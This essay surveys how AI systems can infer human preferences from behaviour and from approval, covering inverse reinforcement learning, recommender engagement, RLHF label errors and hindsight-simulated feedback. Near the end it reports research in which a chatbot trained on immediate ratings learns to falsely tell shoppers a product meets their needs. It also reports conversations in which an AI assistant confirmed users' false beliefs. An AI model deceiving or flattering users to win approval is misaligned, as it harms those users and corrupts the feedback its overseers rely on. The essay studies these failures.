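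Alice's approval of toast could have a milder form of the same fault. She may have absorbed the idea that pleasure in food is slightly shameful, and eating cake may be a sensible response to something her stated view leaves out.

### Why behavior can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of data makes the choice of standard unnecessary. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into behavior and includes all their biases and mistakes. Even if the learner starts with a complete and accurate description of what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

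The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the rewards are. For example, if Alice always takes cake over another food, a planner that always picks cake fits her behavior, even with a reward function that ranks the other food higher.

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of toast | How Alice chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whichever is better | Cake |
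| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whichever is worse | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever it is worth | Cake |

A robot would bake cakes if it accepted the rational explanation and stop baking them if it accepted the anti-rational one. Observing choices among more foods wouldn't show which explanation is right, because reversing both every value and the rule for choosing leaves every choice the same.

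The same thing happens when Alice's choices are noisy. The formula from the first section depends only on β·d, the signal's reliability times the difference in value, so she takes cake 73% of the time whether β and d are both 1 or both −1. A negative β means the signal consistently points away from what the person wants. Doubling d and halving β doesn't matter much, because Alice still values cake more, but reversing both signs reverses what the robot should do.

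Armstrong and Mindermann show that the anti-rational explanation, though it looks absurd, can't be ruled out by preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do with absurd ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Any explanation of Alice must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of that behavior. All three explanations in the table can be built from such a description by adding a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

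The true explanation has the same weakness. Whatever it is, putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner adds only a few characters to the program and doesn't change the behavior. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. A realistic account of human bias would have to state, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

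Whatever the robot does, some reward function fits Alice's behavior and leaves the robot short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Still, people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs they couldn't have learned from observation alone, about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions". Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes β to be positive, which is one such assumption.

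*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that a learner that knows both a person's behavior and how they are irrational can deduce what they want. (This must require that their wants affect what they do, since someone who eats cake from blind habit would eat it whatever they wanted.) *Human irrationality* (2021) goes further and argues that irrational behavior can carry extra information about a person's reward function if the learner models the irrationality correctly. But a learner that wrongly assumes the person is rational can end up with worse estimates than it had before it saw any behavior.

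### Do endorsements supply the missing assumption?

The robot cannot conclude from Alice's approval of toast that her taking cake is a lapse, because approving is also something she does. The theorem covers everything a person would do in every situation, including what they would say when asked for an opinion.

Suppose Alice takes cake at nine meals out of ten, but prefers the robot's toast to its cake in three comparisons out of four. If these proportions are exact, β·d is 2.2 for her demonstrations and −1.1 for her endorsements. The value difference d is the same in both, so adding her endorsements shows that the two reliabilities (β) have opposite signs, but not which one is negative. The data fit perfectly if cake is better by 1, with a β of 2.2 for demonstrations and −1.1 for endorsements, and equally well if toast is better by 1, with both signs reversed.

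The robot has therefore learned that one of the signals is misleading about what she wants, but not which one. It will conclude that she wants toast if the designer assumes her endorsements are at least somewhat reliable, and cake if the designer assumes this about her demonstrations. The designer could use a more detailed model in which she is unreliable only in particular circumstances, such as in the late afternoon or when asked in front of friends, and could test for those. But the model would still need an assumption about which circumstances reveal what she wants.

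One advantage of endorsements is that Alice can approve or disapprove of her own choices as well as of food. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", she is commenting on how her behavior relates to her wants, which the learner doesn't know. But she could be wrong about this too. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality. People tend to overlook their own biases. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a learner took such assessments at face value, what it learned would depend partly on how someone had presented the question.

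Endorsements don't supply the missing assumption, but a designer can make a defensible assumption about them. For Alice and the driver, the most useful target is reflective preference, because either signal can be wrong about it, which gives the designer something to investigate when they disagree. The designer then has to state when each signal is likely to match that preference. For the driver, a reasonable assumption is that passengers will usually pick the car they would want on reflection if they have ridden in both, know which one copies their own driving and have time to think. These conditions matter more than the fact that the evidence is an endorsement. Huck had time to think and was honest about his conclusion, but he had false beliefs about what he owed Jim, so it would have been a mistake to place the same confidence in his judgment.

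## Reasons to discount the demonstrations

A designer who aims at what a person would want on reflection has to ask how closely the person's behavior reflects those wants. The person may have lacked the skill to do what they intended, given in to temptation or habit, held a false belief about the options, or still been learning, or they may have been working around a limit that a machine doesn't have. These causes leave different signs and need different corrections.

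### Limited skill and awkward controls

If a keyboard moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, the arm will follow a staircase path whatever route the person had in mind. A learner that assumes the path shows what the person wanted could mistake this limit of the keyboard for a preference for right-angled turns.

Random slips do limited damage because they fall on both sides of what the person was aiming for, so more demonstrations average them out. Consistent errors are worse, because more demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. For example, a driver who expects the brakes to be stronger than they are will stop too close to the car ahead at every light. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) concerns this kind of error and how to infer people's beliefs about dynamics (what their actions will do) from their behavior.

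If limited skill is the problem, the person will miss a target even when trying to hit it. Suppose a driver leaves 1.4 seconds to the car ahead but settles on 1.8 as a passenger. The designer can ask them to hold 1.8 seconds while driving. If they still average 1.4, their skill or the car's controls may explain the whole difference. If they hold 1.8 easily but return to 1.4 the next morning, the designer should look for another cause.

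### Temptation and habit

Suppose cake gives Alice 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and 10 units of displeasure three periods later, when she feels ill. Toast gives her 1 unit of pleasure and no later displeasure. Over the whole day, cake is worth −4 and toast is worth 1.

People tend to give later outcomes less weight. In a common model called hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of each outcome by 1 plus the delay before it arrives. When Alice is at the table, the two foods are worth

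cake: 6/1 − 10/4 = 3.5  toast: 1/1 = 1.

If she considers the same snack ten periods ahead, they are worth

cake: 6/11 − 10/14 ≈ −0.17  toast: 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

So she takes cake when it is in front of her, but in the morning she approves the robot's plan to make toast that afternoon. One reward function explains both the act and the endorsement. Her preference switches exactly two periods before the snack. It couldn't switch if she discounted by a fixed percentage per period, because waiting would shrink the value of both foods by the same proportion.

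A learner that ignores discounting will misread both the demonstrations and the endorsements. At β = 0.88, the gap of 2.5 at the table leads Alice to choose cake at nine meals out of ten, which looks like a firm preference. At the same β, she would choose toast only 56% of the time when deciding ten periods ahead, because the delay shrinks both values almost to nothing. Her endorsement therefore looks much weaker than her behavior, even though toast is better by 5 over the whole day.

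On this account, temptation should make Alice's approval depend on when the robot asks. She should approve of toast in the morning but of cake when the cake is on the table. If she still approves of toast then, discounting alone can't explain why she keeps eating cake.

A learner can recognize habit when a person's behavior doesn't change with how good the outcome is. A person tempted by cake still responds to how good it is, whereas a person acting from habit may keep reaching into the tin after the cake has gone stale. The learner should give habitual choices almost no weight, because Alice would have made them regardless of what she wanted.

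### Recommendation systems

Online platforms have followed demonstrations on a huge scale by treating clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this would go wrong even if a platform's only goal were its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

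In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Each item is worth v on average to system 2, and the user gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user takes the next item without deciding to. The expected length of a visit and its expected net benefit are

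length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, an average visit lasts 5 items and is worth 5. Suppose the platform changes its content and the average visit grows to 6 items. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer (q = 5/6), the visit is worth 6. If it is only harder to put down (p = 0.5), the visit is worth 4. At p = 5/6, visits last 10 items and are worth nothing, and if p rises further, the user stops visiting. Heavy use followed by abrupt quitting is therefore a sign of temptation. The decision to open the app is also better evidence than the decision to keep scrolling, because in this model system 2 always decides whether to open it.

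Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every impulse as harmful, because content that hooks people may also be better content. When it is, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes a related case against recommenders by drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that inferring preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

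Users who notice the problem may behave strategically. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who tries to steer a platform by refusing some of its content. If the tempting content holds them three times as long as the content they came for, they have to refuse it more than two-thirds of the time before the platform gains by switching to what they came for. Their refusals then reflect what they want the platform to offer, which may differ from how much they dislike each item.

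Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested an alternative. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and trained a separate model to predict each rating. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the articles and were recommended one of the other ten. The comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. For instance, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

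| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterward (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The table shows that people felt better off with articles they enjoyed less. But this was an online survey in which everyone had to read the recommended article, and the researchers had picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between the two answers. Both models also learned from what people said about headlines, so the experiment didn't compare endorsements with recorded behavior. And Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to hold, which is closer to an aspirational preference than a reflective one.

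*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* audited Twitter's engagement-based algorithm using real timelines. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but lower for political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets participants wanted, though tolerable overall, which is a reason to discount demonstrations topic by topic.

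The researchers also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of the roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility toward political opponents than the engagement-based feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Following endorsements could therefore leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets avoided this in the simulation. No one used either simulated feed, and engagement-based ranking had already selected about half of the tweets in the pool, so a platform with more to choose from might get different results.

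### False beliefs about the options

A person can act sensibly on a mistaken belief. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road. The sign of such a mistake is that the behavior changes once the person learns the relevant fact. The person may also visibly backtrack, like someone who walks to a shop, finds it closed and turns around.

The effects of false beliefs are easy to confuse with those of temptation. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small map of places to eat. One character sets out toward a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, perhaps having failed to foresee the temptation. A second takes a longer route to the same café, perhaps to avoid the doughnut shop. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop. If that shop is closed, the second character may have wanted noodles, found it closed and settled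 for the café.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their program models many possible people, each with a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which are open, a discount rate, a level of random noise, and a setting for whether they foresee their own lapses. It calculates how likely each person would be to walk the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is. The resulting probabilities reflect how the inferences depend on each other. For example, if the first character failed to foresee the temptation, the café must be worth more to them than the doughnuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or they wouldn't have stopped. The program still can't infer biases from behavior alone, because it relies on its designers' decision about which biases a person could have.

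In one test, a character went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behavior. Of 50 people who saw all three trips, 54% said the character preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, though for 50 people giving one answer each it should be about 14. With either margin, the result is consistent with an even split. But it suggests that many people don't simply count visits, because counting would favor doughnuts.

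The other two experiments show when people attribute behavior to temptation. In one, 120 participants had seen the character choose the café before and knew that the character had accurate information. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. In the other, 71 participants had no such background, and they gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three explanations highest. But this agreement with human judges doesn't establish that the program is accurate, because a fictional character has no true preference to check against. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

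False beliefs can distort endorsements too. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who compares short clips of a robot searching a grid for treasure. If the person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, they may favor a clip in which it heads left. A learner that knows the robot can't do this, and assumes the person knows it too, will infer that they like the left edge for its own sake.

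Marklund and Van Roy's solution scores each clip by the reward for what it shows plus V, the person's estimate of what will happen next. The learner fits both parts to the person's choices between clips. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward part then ranks whole futures correctly, even if V rests on false beliefs. Their proof assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences over whole futures, and that the person's choices fit some consistent picture of how events will unfold.

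In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but on a grid of only 25 squares it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because V is then equal for both and cancels out. A designer can use such pairs, for example by showing a passenger two lane changes that finish in the same position on the road.

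A value learner can serve people badly if it confuses what they want with what they think will lead to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. If the person likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If the person dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

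Marklund and colleagues also give a toy example in which an agent must wait, then pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, to reach a goal. The goal is worth 100, the intermediate state −1 and waiting 0, and the wait has a 1% chance of ending at each step. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.97 per step. If the learner mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people were always keen to get there, it calculates that staying there earns 5 per step and pursuing the goal only about 1. It therefore stays and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. They make clear that the example is designed to be sensitive to such errors, because the goal is hard to revisit and the intermediate state is easy to remain in.

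### Still learning the task

A person may still be finding out what they like when they give early demonstrations. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers, and a learner that averaged all their choices would underrate thrillers.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can learn by watching such a person. They first assume only that the person is "no-regret", meaning that their average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero over time. The observer can then find the person's favorite by always guessing their most recent choice. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the person's by at most 1.

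The observer can't count on learning anything beyond which option to choose. Someone who takes cake every day may love cake and hate everything else, or may like all foods equally. Both people behave identically and have no regret, so Alice's robot would know to serve her cake but not what to offer when the cake ran out. For the same reason, any method of estimating the whole reward function has a case in which its total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

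Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result if the person chooses according to the β formula while their estimates of the options converge on the truth. The observer can then estimate how much the person values each option from how often they pick it, and under suitable conditions the average error shrinks toward zero. Occasional second-best choices help the observer because they show how the other options compare. The guarantee requires that β is known and that the person tries every option at least once, and it weakens when they pick some options very rarely. It is still a conjecture that an observer could also predict this person's choice probabilities with a shrinking average error. Real people may not fit either model, since both assume that learning eventually succeeds.

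When a person is still learning a task, their choices move in a consistent direction and become steadier. Random errors have no direction, and lapses from temptation recur whenever the temptation does. If the designer sees signs of learning, they should give later demonstrations more weight. This drift could instead mean that the person's tastes are changing, and endorsements help to distinguish the two. If a new driver always approved of a self-driving car's caution and slowly came to drive that way themselves, they were probably learning. If their approval shifted along with their driving, their preferences may have changed.

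### Constraints that would not bind the machine

Sometimes a demonstration is the best the person could do, but a machine could do better. Drivers slow down in fog because they can't see far, so a car with radar that copied their speed might drive more slowly than it needs to.

Effort could explain Alice's behavior without any lapse on her part. Suppose toast is worth 1.1 more to her than cake, but the effort of mashing an avocado and cleaning up lowers the value of toast by 3.3, while cake only has to come out of the tin. When she serves herself, cake is ahead by 2.2, so at β = 1 she takes it nine times out of ten. When the robot does the work, toast is ahead by 1.1 and she picks it three times out of four. Both signals are sound, and the robot should make toast. If it ignored the effort, it would have to conclude that one of the signals was misleading. Behavior caused by a constraint changes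 when the constraint is removed, so the robot could test for one by setting out both foods ready to eat and seeing which she takes.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts without seeing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they care about packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, judged by their true preferences, and the robot's inference shifts strongly toward the opposite of those preferences. But some mistaken assumptions do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had may be able to choose an assumption that would do less harm if it were wrong.

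### When behavior deserves to be believed

With five explanations to choose from, a designer could dismiss almost any behavior they wish the person didn't want. In the cake example, the later harm of 10 was an assumption. If the harm is less than 5, Alice prefers cake however far ahead she chooses, and there is no lapse to correct. A robot that treated her eating as a mistake because "everyone knows" cake is bad for people would be imposing its designer's view. The robot needs evidence about Alice, such as how she feels three hours later or whether her choice reverses when she makes it in advance.

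*Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a similar difficulty in economics, where people's choices turned out to be systematically inconsistent. This shows that some choices are poor guides to welfare, but not which ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with system 2, which is a decision about which preferences count rather than a finding.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* proposes a working presumption that people are the best judges of their own well-being if they have adequate information and are sufficiently free of bias. To apply it, the article suggests looking at what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively, when they are free of biases such as overweighting the present, and when they consider all the relevant factors. Evidence that a demonstration is a mistake can therefore come from the same person's choices under better conditions, and need not come from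 someone else's opinion of what is good for them.

Repetition, sacrifice and information each strengthen a demonstration in a different way. Repetition rules out random slips, but eating cake ninety times is no better evidence against temptation than eating it nine times. A sacrifice is more informative if the person accepts it in advance. If Alice decides at breakfast to cross town in the rain for cake that afternoon, impulse is a poor explanation. Sacrifice alone proves less, since people pay a great deal for cigarettes they wish they didn't smoke. When people pay to restrict their own later choices, that is evidence against following those choices. Information rules out the simplest false beliefs, though a well-informed person can still give in to temptation.

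Behavior is also a useful guide, despite the criticism of engagement. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommendations based on "actual" preferences beat random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings increased consumer surplus substantially compared with a standard bestseller list. But economists usually calculate consumer surplus from choices, so giving in to temptation might count as a gain.

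The designer should start by assuming that the driving reflects what the driver wants, then look for specific reasons to discount it. If someone has followed at the same distance for years, on clear roads, when they weren't in a hurry and knew the risks, one pleasant ride in a more cautious car isn't enough to show that they have been driving wrongly. The designer has reason to discount the driving if the driver leaves more room whenever they have time to spare, or tries to keep a longer gap and can't.

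## Reasons to discount the endorsement

A designer who finds a fault in someone's driving or eating can't assume the person's approval is any sounder. People may approve of behavior because it flatters them, because they don't know what it leads to, or because they are watching and don't have to act. The evidence for these three failures varies a good deal in quality.

### A flattering self-image

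Approving of something can be pleasant in itself. Suppose Alice would enjoy cake 1 unit more than toast, but saying yes to toast makes her feel sensible, which is worth 2 units to her. Her answers then favor toast by 1 unit, and at β = 1 she says she prefers it 73% of the time. The robot would get the same answers from someone who enjoyed toast 1 unit more than cake.

If Alice would feel sensible while eating the toast, that good feeling is part of what the toast gives her, and the robot should count it. The feeling misleads the robot only if it comes from saying yes, because then she has already had it before the robot starts cooking.

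*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* offers some evidence that people describe their preferences in a flattering way. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work imagined that they were project managers at a large technology company. Each person compared 15 pairs of situations and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The 16 situations varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much they mattered.

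Effort predicted which situations people picked (correlation ρ = 0.60) and urgency did not (ρ ≈ 0), yet people ranked urgency first on average. The researchers then tested three simple rules for predicting the choices, each weighting the factors differently.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
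| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers' phrase "complete preference inversion" is too strong. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so people ranked them almost equally, but the rule gave urgency a third more weight. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is 27 choices out of 750. The winning weights also seem to come from the same choices they were then used to predict, which would give them an advantage. Urgency could also have mattered to individuals even though its average effect was zero, if some people wanted help with urgent emails and others trusted only themselves with them.

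The self-image explanation is the researchers' conjecture. They suggest that wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. They also suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember because they are stressful, which would produce the same rankings even if self-image played no part. In support, they point out that people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. However, the reflections covered 2.8 themes on average, compared with about one in the earlier reasons, so mentions of most themes would have risen. Mentions of effort also roughly doubled.

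Among people who were uncomfortable with AI, the rankings correlated negatively with their own choices (ρ = −0.55). That is what we might expect if they were embarrassed to want help, so it fits the conjecture. But nobody measured embarrassment, and the group was probably small, since every member ranked urgency first. Even among people comfortable with AI, the rankings barely correlated with the choices (ρ = 0.09).

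A designer can conclude from the experiment that people's explanations of why they like something are poor guides to what they will like next, but nobody in it judged a draft written by an AI. Basu's students, who favored the car they mistook for their own, are still better evidence that self-image distorts approval itself.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

People can also give sincere reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better response from pairs of AI responses, as annotators do when they supply data for RLHF. Wu then asked them, on a new page, to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that presented it as their choice. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

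In one case, the two responses explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant picked the explanation that involved Venus. The response swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, and Wu reports that their participants noticed about 13% of the swaps as they happened. In studies of moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. People may keep better track of opinions they already hold than of judgments they have just made about something unfamiliar.

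The 91% figure is not the error rate of endorsements, because nobody swaps the answers in an ordinary survey and the participants' original choices may have been sound. Participants also had to spot each swap from memory, because the page displayed only one response. Nine people who reported no swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterward, so some noticed without objecting.

The experiment does undermine the explanations. If people can fluently defend a response they rejected, a passenger's confident account of why they liked the cautious car adds little to the fact that they picked it. The learner may also change the preference it is trying to measure. Wu describes earlier experiments in which people came to favor a face after being wrongly told they had chosen it, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If Alice's robot mixed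 up its records and wrongly told her how much she had liked yesterday's toast, she might approve of today's for that reason.

Many approvals may be weak. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. To test the effect of bad labels, Wu reversed some of the labels and then trained models to predict people's preferences. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a designer would probably not notice. But reversing about 16% for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the margin by which the model separated better responses from worse ones.

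The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People's approval is presumably also least stable when the options are close, so errors in endorsements are likely to occur in the comparisons where they do the most harm.

### Approving before the consequences arrive

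People often approve of something before they know how it will turn out. For example, a passenger might rate a ride before finding out whether it made them late for work. This differs from temptation, because even a patient person can't weigh a later harm they don't know about.

The largest study of this problem is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025 for three risks. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the neighbors are spying on them. It might replace the user's value judgments, for example by declaring their partner toxic. Or it might take over actions that should express the user's own values, for example by writing a breakup message for them to send unchanged. Anthropic estimates that severe cases were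 rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether users approved by using a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these interactions overall, and to a higher percentage of those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

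In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many wrote back that they regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up rate was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own.

In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies and other fictions, and some had ended relationships or canceled subscriptions as a result. Most users in this group, by contrast, kept their false beliefs, and conversations of this kind had an above-average thumbs-up rate. People therefore revised their approval after acting on an AI's advice only when they could recognize that something had gone wrong.

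Several features of the data weaken these comparisons. The signs that researchers used to identify users who had acted against their values often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the cases were selected. Anthropic also acknowledges that people who rate conversations may differ from other users. Nobody rated a more careful answer to the same question, so we can't tell whether users preferred the risky answers or were easier to please when they came for reassurance.

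Timing could also inflate the approval rate for risky conversations. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while risky conversations became more common. Pooling the months would make risky conversations look better liked than average even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month.

Some of the approval may also have been justified. In one of the test conversations that Sharma and colleagues generated separately, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop work and eat. The other recommends the same thing but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The researchers' grader classified the first answer as disempowering, but a hungry, overwhelmed person might well want it on reflection. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings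 could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

The researchers also tested whether a model trained to predict human preferences would reward disempowering answers. On 360 test prompts, picking the answers the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. A developer who trains on carefully collected preferences may therefore get a less distorted signal than thumbs ratings alone would provide, though this model didn't discourage disempowering answers either.

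### Asking again with hindsight

If people approve too early, the designer can wait and ask later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a quicker version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the system simulates what would probably happen next and shows the result before asking for a rating.

They argue that immediate approval depends on the person's forecast of the outcome, which the AI can influence. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of those on offer has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them is 8K, the shopper buys it and is happier at first, but is disappointed when it arrives. If the developer trains the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the chatbot learns to make the false claim.

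Even an imperfect simulation can remove this incentive. Liang and colleagues generate the outcome without letting the chatbot's claims affect it, so misleading the customer can't improve the result they see. Errors in the simulation may still teach the chatbot the wrong things.

Researchers trained one version of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, then tested both with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret. They scored utility as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was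 to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer who compared the chatbots only by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them, even though people who used the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

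Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings tracked utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not detectably for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). How much to trust an endorsement therefore depends partly on what produced the endorsed behavior. The same users' approval is weaker evidence if the system has learned to win approval. This problem is specific to endorsements, because a driver's own commute, for example, can't have been optimized to please a judge.

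The experiment favored hindsight because the requirement was clear and the researchers told buyers whether their purchase met it. Real consequences are often ambiguous, and the Claude users who adopted false beliefs had nobody to tell them the beliefs were false. The feedback used to train both chatbots came from a language model playing a customer, although the final test used real people.

A single outcome can also mislead. A car that drives sensibly may still arrive late because of an accident ahead, and an irritated passenger might blame the car's caution. Simulation helps because the designer can show a typical range of outcomes instead of whatever happened that day.

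### Judging without having to act

A person who judges behavior avoids many of the pressures they would face if they had to act. They may have no deadline, spend no money and do none of the work. Whether this makes their judgment better or worse depends on which pressures they avoid.

When Alice gives her approval, she is right to ignore the effort of mashing the avocado, because the robot would do it. She should still consider burdens that remain hers, such as the price of avocados. Time pressure can distort a driver's choices, but it can also reflect real consequences that should count. A driver who is late may panic and follow too closely, and a relaxed passenger can judge the driving without that panic. But if the passenger is in a simulator, they also don't face the consequences of being late.

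Suppose a driver values the comfort of a more cautious car at 1, and each extra minute on the way to work subtracts 0.25. On a short test ride with nowhere to go, the cautious car is better by 1, and at β = 1 they choose it 73% of the time. On the real commute it takes six minutes longer, which subtracts 1.5, so it is worse by 0.5 and they would choose it only 38% of the time. Repeating the test ride would make the learner more confident in its mistaken conclusion that the driver wants the cautious car.

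Economists call a related problem hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that measured both amounts. The median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies found far larger gaps. This moderate bias wouldn't necessarily change which option people prefer. If Alice exaggerates what she would pay for toast and for cake by the same proportion, she still ranks them correctly. The bias matters more when only one option has drawbacks that are easy to overlook when imagining it.

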